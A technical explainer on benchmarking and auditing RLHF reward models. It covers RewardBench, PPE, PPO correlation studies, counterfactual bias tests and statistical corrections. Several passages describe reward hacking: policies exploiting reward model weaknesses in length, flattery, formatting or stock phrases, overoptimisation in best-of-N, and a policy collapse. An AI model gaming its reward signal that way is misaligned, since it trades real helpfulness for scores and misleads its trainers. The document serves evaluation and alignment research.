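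The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, and a reward model wins if it scores the chosen one higher. The overall score is the average over four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Three of the top five models on the first leaderboard were implicit reward models, which are by-products of DPO. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard, and the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because the best scores have passed 97%. Some parts were easy from the start. In one set of chat prompts, the chosen responses average about 2,300 characters and the rejected ones about 650, so a reward model that simply preferred longer responses would do well there. In the sets that call for a refusal, the chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones.

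RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts with responses that differ in style and length, to test whether a reward model can still identify the correct one. reWordBench, which tests typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench, which tests other languages, draw on the same prompts. Any overlap between a model's training data and RewardBench therefore affects these scores too. RMB takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and uses an LLM judge to decide which response is better. A high RMB score means that the reward model's preferences match that judge's, including any biases.

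*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The human preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Good scores on this part look low because people disagree about which answer is better. The best individual reward model tested agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of strong LLM judges agreed with 68.6%.

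The correctness part uses 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers. For each prompt, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers from one model, so the answers have a similar style and the mistakes are ones that a model makes naturally. The format also allows a small-scale test for overoptimisation. The reward model selects the answer it scores highest from the first answer, then the first two, and so on up to 32. If its selections become less accurate as the number of answers grows, it is selecting answers that exploit it. This happened with many reward models on the coding test. Two well-known reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, ranked working code above faulty code in only 44% and 49% of coding pairs, respectively.

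| Benchmark | Prompts | What decides the right answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing test sets | Curated and checked labels | One of two |
| RM-Bench | RewardBench's prompts | Correctness, with style and length varied | One of two |
| RMB | WildChat | An LLM judge | Pairs and larger sets |
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | One of two |
| PPE, correctness | Five existing tests | Automatic checks | Pairs and sets of 32 |
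| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished user prompts | Correctness, checked by several methods | One of four |

### RewardBench 2 and its leading models

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations and found no overlap. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest.

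- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether it notices false statements. GPT-4o and Claude each labelled the answers, and Malik and colleagues dropped the cases on which the two disagreed, about 30%.
- Precise Instruction Following (160) adds a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", which a program can check. All four responses come from the same model, so that general quality doesn't give the answer away.
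- Math (183) ranges from school geometry to college calculus. Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand.
- Safety (450) tests when to refuse and when to comply, and leaves out subjects on which developers disagree.
- Focus (495) pairs a proper answer with answers to slightly different questions.
- Ties (102) has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

The one-in-four format, in which guessing would score 25%, lowers scores compared with the first RewardBench even if the material is no harder. A reward model that preferred the correct answer to each wrong one 90% of the time would rank it first in only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of cases, if the three comparisons were independent. Part of the 20-point drop that Malik and colleagues report for leading models therefore comes from the format.

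The Ties score comes closer to measuring bias than any other score in these benchmarks. It combines two conditions, that every correct answer scores above every wrong one and that the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers, red, green and blue, at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and a wrong answer, brown, at 3.0. The spread is 0.8 and the gap is 1.2, so the model meets both conditions. If red scored 8.0 instead, the ranking would still be right, but the spread of 3.8 would exceed the gap. A policy trained on those scores would gain more from switching from blue to red than from switching from brown to blue.

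The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts carry as much weight as the 495 Focus prompts. With so few prompts in some domains, chance alone moves a typical average by roughly 2 points in either direction. Small gaps in the ranking therefore mean little. These are six of the 21 leading entries in the version that Malik and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026:

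| Reward model | Average | Ties | Focus | Safety | Math | Instructions | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 |
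| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 72.9 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 79.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 69.9 |

An 8B scalar model has the highest average score, ahead of judges many times its size. However, models with similar averages can differ widely on parts of the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is within 2 points of PGRM overall but trails it by 16 on Ties. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods for the general-purpose judges and reported the better result, which slightly inflates those judges' scores.

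The ranking reflects the field in about September 2025. The file history of Ai2's *reward-bench* leaderboard shows that Ai2 had added PGRM a few weeks earlier. Developers have since replaced the general-purpose models in the ranking, so the ranking is a poor guide to how well a current model would judge. By August 2026, a Stanford database held results for 188 models on Malik and colleagues' benchmark and still listed the benchmark as unsaturated.

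### Benchmark scores and best-of-16 results

Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-N sampling, using 113 models, some public and some their own. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early training stage of Tulu 3, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and conversation. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded the picks. Across the 113 models, average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on the seven tests. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and Focus and Ties were less predictive.

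This is strong evidence for the use it covers. A correlation of 0.87 means the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation in results. But the reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among a handful of good candidates. Malik and colleagues also chose a weak model to write the answers. When stronger models wrote them, so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on the seven tests no longer correlated with one another. The benchmark is therefore likely to predict results less well for a team that samples from a strong policy.

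### What happened in PPO

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model against 17 of their own reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. They compared the results with Tulu 3 8B DPO, which had learned from the same kind of preference data without a reward model and averaged 60.3.

Twelve of the 17 reward models started from a Tulu 3 model and were trained on the Tulu preference data, whose prompts the PPO runs also used. Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled three of these 12 by flipping preferences in the training data. Of the other five reward models, three started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two were trained only on Skywork's preference data.

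| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, Tulu prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Tulu prompts, flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

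Among the nine sound and matching reward models, the benchmark score made no visible difference to the trained policies. The reward models' scores spanned 19 points, but the policies ended within 1.2 points of one another, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. The benchmark was useful for identifying the spoiled models. The worst of these scored 6.1, which means it ranked answers far worse than chance, and training with it lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

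The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and produced the smallest gains among the unspoiled ones. One scored 72.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy's result from 54.1 to 54.5. A spoiled but matching model that scored 42.0 did at least as well as any of the three. Across the 14 unspoiled models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between benchmark score and PPO result. The most accurate reward models in this experiment also happened to be the mismatched ones, so the correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

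In a nearly controlled comparison, one Tulu-based and two Llama-based reward models were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The Tulu-based model scored 67.9 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 60.4. The Llama-based models scored higher on the benchmark, at 72.9 and 71.9, but produced worse policies, at 54.5 and 55.8. Both families descend from the raw Llama 3.1 8B, so a shared ancestor wasn't enough to prevent this gap. However, reward models built on a later Tulu stage than the policy worked well. Repeating the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

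The effect of the prompts is smaller and harder to interpret. A Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork's data led to a score of 58.5, while one trained the same way on both Skywork's and Tulu's data led to 60.4. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to the mismatch in prompts. But the Tulu data also contains answers written by the policy's own starting model, so reward models trained on it may have benefited from seeing the kind of text they would later score.

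It is unclear why lineage matters so much. The Llama-based reward models did better than all the others at best-of-16, where they chose among answers from the same model that PPO then trained, so they could evidently rank that model's initial answers. Either their rankings became less accurate as training changed the policy, or the problem was something other than ranking, such as the size of the gaps between their scores. The experiment used only one starting policy and one alternative base model, so other mismatches may not lower performance by the same 4 to 6 points.

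Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. The similar results for the nine matching models therefore show what a team can get by stopping training at the right moment, not what would happen if it continued. An average over nine tests could also hide a habit such as OpenAI's goblins.

### Taking the recipe

Based on these results, Malik and colleagues advise reusing a top reward model's recipe rather than its checkpoint. A team planning PPO would find a high-scoring model with public data and settings, then train its own reward model on that data, starting from the model that will become the policy. It should add preference pairs for the kind of prompts it will use in PPO. In the comparison above, switching to a reward model from the policy's own lineage lowered the benchmark score by about 5 points and raised the trained policy's score by about 5 or 6.

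Retraining a reward model on the same data is practical when the dataset is small, and Skywork's 2024 set has only about 80,000 pairs. But a new model trained on those pairs learns ArmoRM's preferences from the labels, just as the original did, and a different base model can add other preferences. The retrained model therefore needs its own audit, and test results for the downloaded checkpoint only suggest where to look.

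### Human votes on nine downloaded reward models

Frick and colleagues ran the experiment closest to reusing a third-party reward model for training. They used each of nine released reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Seven of the reward models came from other teams, and two came from a group that overlaps with theirs. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as the chosen response, with a randomly drawn lower-ranked answer, as the rejected one, and trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models and cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

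| Reward model used for training | RewardBench | PPE correctness | Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | – | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | – | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.8 | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| *None (starting model)* | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
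| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The best policy led the starting model by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, and three of those four had the highest RewardBench scores in the table. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the human verdicts. Because they had picked the nine from among RewardBench's strong performers, this shows only that the benchmark couldn't rank good models, and it might still detect bad ones.

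PPE's own measures did better. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models, rather than single answers, predicted almost nothing. Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the most informative. Using a reward model's results in its weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

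These correlations rest on nine points, so a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures before singling out the best. Votes on Chatbot Arena supplied data for both the benchmark and the outcome. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for the style of the answers, the human preference measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them about as well as before.

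Lineage doesn't seem to have mattered here. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B didn't help, even though it descends from the same model that Frick and colleagues trained, while InternLM2-7B-Reward helped despite coming from an unrelated family. The training method may explain the difference from the PPO results. With DPO, each reward model scored only answers that the starting model had already written, much as in best-of-N sampling, and never had to score new answers from the policy as it changed. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

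Both projects found that, among reasonably good reward models, leaderboard position is a weak predictor of how the resulting policy will perform. Neither tested the case that matters most to someone reusing a reward model, which is running PPO with a downloaded model and having people judge the result. Malik and colleagues ran PPO, but with reward models they had trained themselves and without new human judgements, while Frick and colleagues used downloaded models and human voters but did not run PPO.

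### Using a score as a filter

Auditors can first use a benchmark to check their own set-up. Malik and colleagues, who mostly used H100 processors, report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run for an 8B reward model and half an hour for a 70B one. If the score is well below the published one, the most likely cause is a wrong template or setting, which would also affect every later test.

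A low score that survives this check is a good reason to reject a model. In the PPO runs, the weakest reward model that worked well scored 49.8, and the best spoiled one scored 42.0. The threshold for that policy was between these scores, but it may differ for other policies. The lowest domain score deserves a separate check, especially if the policy will train on prompts from that domain. For example, a reward model that is weak at mathematics is a bad choice for training a mathematics tutor, even if its average score is high.

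The importance of the remaining candidates' ranking depends on the planned use. For best-of-N sampling or data filtering, a higher score is a fair reason to prefer one model to another. Lambert recommended RewardBench 2 for these two uses in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. For PPO, a matching lineage should outweigh a benchmark lead of several points.

Even a high benchmark score doesn't rule out bias in a reward model, because a small bonus for length or flattery hardly changes its accuracy. RRM-32B matched its rival on three benchmarks, but the policy trained on it later collapsed. To find such a bonus, an auditor needs pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the suspected attribute.

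## Designing paired tests and judging whether a difference is real

Long answers will probably score higher than short ones in the easiest test for a length bonus, which is to score a few thousand existing answers and compare them by length. This doesn't show that the reward model rewards length, because long answers are often also more complete. A reward model that ignored length and rewarded only completeness would produce the same pattern.

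Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that comparing average scores can mislead. They used a classifier whose behaviour they already knew. It rates how positive a film review is, and length should not affect its ratings. From one collection of reviews, they built a series of test sets in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The apparent effect of length grew from set to set, even though the classifier stayed the same. When they measured the effect by rewriting reviews instead, it stayed near zero. On real reward models, comparing averages exaggerated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of sentiment.

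An auditor can avoid this problem with counterfactual pairs, each made of two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute. Both versions answer the same prompt, so their scores are comparable, and subtracting one score from the other cancels out the effect of everything they share. Pairs also let the auditor test attributes that rarely occur naturally. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested 17 attributes on answers from six open models. Eleven appeared in fewer than 10% of those answers, and five never appeared.

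### Bias strength and the judge's win rate

Wang and colleagues define the bias strength of a reward model $r$ towards an attribute $A$ as the average score difference within the pairs:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big].$$

Here $y_{A=1}$ is the version with the attribute and $y_{A=0}$ the version without it. If three pairs give differences of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.8, the bias strength is 0.4.

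A reward model should favour some attributes, such as correctness, so a positive $R(A)$ is not in itself a fault. To separate good preferences from bad ones, Wang and colleagues show the same pairs to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and score each pair 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The average score is the judge's win rate, $J(A)$. They call an attribute a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge disfavours it.

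This rule excludes attributes that the judge neither favors nor disfavors. On Python debugging questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored answers about 0.9 higher when they ended with "Hope this helps!" The judge's win rate was 0.50, so the preference doesn't count as a bias, although a policy trained on those scores might end every answer that way. The goblins in OpenAI's models' answers were a similar case, because they were harmless in a single answer but became tiresome over thousands. An auditor should therefore also list attributes with a large $R(A)$ and a $J(A)$ near 0.5, and decide about each one separately.

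Both numbers depend on the prompts. The same Skywork model had no measurable preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts but a strong one on requests for how-to guides. The test prompts should therefore resemble those the team plans to use in training.

### What rewriters change by accident

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so auditors usually have a language model rewrite existing responses. The rewriter rarely changes only what it was asked to change. Reber and colleagues showed this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews so that they no longer did. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

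Rewriters also tend to produce tidy, well-formatted text whatever the request, so a comparison between an original and its rewrite partly measures how much the reward model favors tidiness.

Length is hard to hold constant when testing another attribute. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional to the refusal "I can't help with that" lengthened the answer from five words to 18. Changing length alone is also hard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a lengthened answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so it also differs in detail and jargon.

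Some attributes don't apply to some texts. For example, when Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the question ended up asking whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". In other cases, GPT-4o answered a question instead of rewriting it. Reading a few dozen pairs before scoring them is a quick way to catch such failures.

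### Minimal edits and several rewriters

The first remedy is to give the rewriters strict instructions. Wang and colleagues told theirs to make minimal, targeted changes, to keep the length, style and tone, and to leave any mistakes or harmful content in place unless the attribute required otherwise. They then tested the results in two ways that an auditor can copy. They checked whether the rewrites contained the attribute, and more than 90% did for 16 of the 17 attributes. They also showed pairs to a language model and asked it to guess what had changed, which it got essentially right 93% of the time.

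The second remedy is to use rewriters from different companies, because they are less likely to make the same accidental changes. The table gives the bias strengths Wang and colleagues measured for four attributes, using three rewriters for each.

| Attribute | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 |
| Claim to have run a search | +2.68 | +0.19 | +0.67 |
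| Vocabulary of cognitive psychology | +2.22 | +0.42 | +0.24 |
| Long bullets in ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

The three rewriters give consistent results for the quotation. For the other attributes, most of the effect seen with GPT-5 mini disappears with the other two, so something other than the attribute probably raised the scores of GPT-5 mini's rewrites. GPT-5 mini may be the outlier each time because Wang and colleagues, to save money, used it alone when searching for candidate attributes. Such a search favours attributes that happen to score well with that one rewriter. An auditor who chooses attributes with one rewriter should confirm them with others.

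Wang and colleagues required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. They computed a p-value for each rewriter, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large if the attribute had no effect, then doubled the middle value. After they also corrected for testing 17 attributes, 13 passed for the reward model, and 10 of those also passed for the judge.

The attributes were mostly rare, so Wang and colleagues generally used the original response as the version without the attribute and used rewriters only to create the version with it. If all three rewriters also polished the text, the effect of that polish would be counted as part of the attribute's effect, and using three rewriters would not correct for it.

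### Rewriting both versions

Reber and colleagues deal with shared polish by rewriting twice. The rewriter first adds the attribute to a response $y$ that lacks it, giving $y'$. It then removes the attribute from $y'$, giving $y''$. The auditor ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

$$\delta = r(x, y') - r(x, y'').$$

For a response that already has the attribute, the order is reversed. Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so the polish it adds cancels out. In the film review example, the review scored −5.6 after both the first rewrite and the second, which restored the opening vowel, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

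Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos both when adding praise and when removing it satisfies this assumption, but inventing facts when lengthening answers without deleting as many when shortening them violates it. The second is that the accidental changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold in practice, and the researchers concede that judging the quality of a rewrite remains subjective.

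Comparing $y''$ with the original also provides a check on the rewriter. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, the two would score about the same, so a shift in the average score shows how much the rewriting itself changes scores. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost only about $60.

Adding an attribute can have a different effect from removing it, so an auditor should report the two separately. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, and tested each explanation in both directions. In the best set-up for the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, adding the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response raised its score in 65% of cases. Removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response lowered its score in 59%. Both happened in only 48%, so about a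 quarter of the explanations that passed the first test failed the second. The effect of adding an attribute matters more if the worry is that a policy will pick up a new habit, because that is the change the policy would make.

### Comparing with an ordinary paraphrase

Language models react to almost any change in wording, so a test of one attribute can pick up this general sensitivity. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text, and only five of 120 tests remained significant. Matching the size of the edit matters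 because a paraphrase that alters more of the text can change more answers. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%.

These experiments tested models that answer questions, not reward models. $R(A)$ is less vulnerable than a count of changed answers because random rises and falls in score tend to cancel in an average, while every changed answer adds to the count. But if a rewriter's wording raises scores on average, $R(A)$ includes that rise. The auditor can measure it by having the same rewriter paraphrase each response without adding the attribute. If adding an attribute raises the score by 0.5 and a paraphrase of the same size raises it by 0.4, the attribute accounts for about 0.1.

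Some effects remain after this comparison. Yang and colleagues also asked two Qwen3 models whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the subject female shifted the answers towards "nurse" clearly more than a paraphrase did.

### Checking the judge against people

The rule for identifying a bias depends on the judge disfavoring what people would dislike. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, $J(A)$ rises above 0.5 and the attribute is left off the list of biases. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little because the biases they found are plainly undesirable, and their published examples mostly support this, but their argument covers only the biases on the list.

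Bharadwaj and colleagues found a case where this could happen. They made pairs by rewriting twice, as in Reber and colleagues' method, and had both people and LLM judges compare the two versions. People judged 100 pairs for each attribute, with each result decided by a majority of three judgements. The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. An auditor using one of these judges could never have classed a preference for flattery as a bias under the rule. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to test that.

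Human checks are expensive, so it makes sense to use them where the judge is least reliable. The most important attributes to check are those with a large $R(A)$ and a $J(A)$ near or above 0.5. People should also check attributes such as flattery, where judges have a known weakness, and any reward model whose training labels came from a model related to the judge. Triple spaces between words, for which the judge's win rate was 0.02, are clearly undesirable and don't need a human check.

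A panel the size of the one Bharadwaj and colleagues used can detect only large disagreements. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 80% from 50%, but not 55% from 50%.

### From differences to a verdict

An average difference may be due to chance, and a real difference may be too small to matter. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems in one procedure. It starts from ordinary preference pairs and tests whether an irrelevant change to the prompt or the responses lowers the reward model's confidence about which response is better.

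For each pair, the procedure computes the reward model's confidence in the better response $y_c$ over the worse one $y_r$ with the Bradley–Terry formula, $M_i = \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. It then applies a change, called a perturbation, and computes the new confidence $M_i'$. The difference $\Delta_i = M_i - M_i'$ is positive if confidence falls. Comparing each pair with itself keeps differences in difficulty between pairs from obscuring the result.

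Two statistics summarise the $N$ differences, whose mean is $\bar\Delta$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{N}}.$$

Suppose an auditor has 200 pairs, and confidence falls by 0.06 on average with a standard deviation of 0.20. The effect size is $0.06/0.20 = 0.30$, and $t = 0.06/(0.20/\sqrt{200}) \approx 4.2$.

A permutation test turns $t$ into a p-value without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, which Zang and colleagues found they often don't. If the perturbation had no effect, it would be arbitrary which of a pair's two confidences came from the perturbed version, and swapping them would only reverse the sign of the difference. The test therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes $t$, and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the repetitions produce a $t$ at least as large as the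 real one, then

$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

In the example, random flips would almost never reach 4.2. If none of the 9,999 repetitions gives a difference that large, $p$ is 0.0001. The added 1 keeps the p-value above zero, because a limited number of repetitions can't show that the probability is zero.

A reward model fails only if $p$ is below a chosen threshold and the effect size exceeds a tolerance the auditor set in advance. Both conditions are needed. With only 20 pairs, the same fall of 0.06 would give a $t$ of 1.3, which could easily be chance. With 20,000 pairs, a fall of 0.003 would give a $t$ of 2.1 and count as significant, though its effect size would be only 0.015. The auditor should also report the average difference before it is divided by the spread, because a fall of about 0.01 in nearly every pair has a tiny spread and therefore a large effect size, but may not matter.

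The same sign-flipping test works for $R(A)$, with score differences in place of confidence differences. Detecting small biases takes many pairs. Wang and colleagues used roughly 250 pairs per rewriter, which typically gave a margin of error of about 0.3 points. They could not have detected a bonus of 0.1, the size that raised a habit from 10% to 45% of answers in the worked example of PPO training. Cutting the margin to 0.1 takes nine times as many pairs, or about 2,250. Whether that precision is worth the extra pairs depends on the spread of the model's scores and the planned KL penalty.

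### Controlling false alarms

An audit tests many attributes, and each test can raise a false alarm. With ten independent tests at a 5% threshold, a flawless reward model would still fail at least one of them 40% of the time.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues used it because they considered avoiding false positives more important than finding every bias. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the attributes it flags. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/L$, and flags the attributes with the $k$ smallest p-values.

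Suppose five of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, and the rest are above 0.2. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, so it flags two. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so it flags all five. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for a first screen, where a later test will catch false positives, but a decision to reject a model calls for Bonferroni.

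Zang and colleagues adapt Benjamini–Hochberg to groups of related tests. They divide each test's p-value threshold by an estimate of the probability that the perturbation has no effect. If the estimate is 0.5 for changes to the responses, the threshold for those tests doubles. This makes real effects easier to detect where they are common, but the result also depends on how accurate the estimate is.

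### An audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues tested 26 widely used reward models with ten perturbations, five that add noise to the prompt and five that restyle the responses. The table shows how many models' confidence fell significantly on the chat questions of RM-Bench.

| Perturbation | Changes | Models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Responses | 22 |
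| Synonyms for key words | Responses | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation, expansion and Markdown structure | Responses | 11 |
| Markdown structure | Responses | 9 |
| Expansion into a longer version | Responses | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |

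Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both prompt and response perturbations, but the significance marks in their results show only 15 failing on both, with seven failing on response perturbations only and four on neither. Either way, most of the models showed a weaker preference for the better answer after changes that shouldn't matter. The models were fairly stable on mathematics and code but much less stable on chat and safety questions.

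The two most damaging perturbations are also the hardest to interpret. A translation or a clumsy synonym can blur the difference that made one response better, in which case the reward model's confidence should fall. A matched paraphrase, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would help to distinguish this from a flaw in the reward model. A team whose policy will only write English can give the translation result little weight.

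The test counts only falls in confidence. Expanding the responses and adding Markdown structure both raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49 (negative values mean a rise). The model therefore passes on structure, even though that shift is larger than the fall of 0.45 that made it fail on synonyms. An auditor interested in sensitivity to style should check for shifts in both directions.

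The procedure also does not measure a bonus for an attribute. If a reward model adds 2 points to any response with bullet points, adding bullets to both responses raises both scores by 2 and leaves the confidence unchanged. A policy could still gain those 2 points by adding bullets, so the procedure complements $R(A)$ but cannot replace it.

### Do the results predict how a policy turns out?

Zang and colleagues used ten reward models to test whether the audit predicts training results. Five had done well in the audit and five had done badly. With each reward model, they used PPO to train two policies from the same Llama 3 8B model. One policy trained under normal conditions, while the other trained on prompts that included the noise from the audit and received instructions that led it to write in the perturbed styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, ignoring style, format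 and language.

The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the less often its second policy won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in the reward model's accuracy under perturbation, a more traditional measure, had a correlation of only −0.261 with the same results. With ten models, that is indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that measuring confidence reveals problems that measuring accuracy misses.

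The −0.881 figure probably overstates how well the audit would predict an ordinary training run. Choosing five good and five bad models leaves out the middle of the range, where prediction is hardest. The training environment contained the same perturbations as the audit, and the prompts came from the same chat questions. The win rate also compares each policy only with its own counterpart from normal training, so a reward model that produced two equally bad policies would appear to have done well.

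## Testing for length and formatting preferences

Researchers noticed early that reward models favour long answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on general questions, technical questions and conversations. They then repeated the training without a reward model, giving higher rewards to answers closer to a target length, which they set above the starting policy's average. A simulated panel of LLM raters preferred the answers from this length-based training to the starting policy's in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for training with ordinary reward models.

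The raters' own preference for long answers may explain part of the result, but not all of it. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave even longer text on two of the tasks, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. The reward models also amplified a mild preference for length in their data. The longer response won 56% to 63% of the preference pairs, but among eight answers to the same prompt, score correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 on average.

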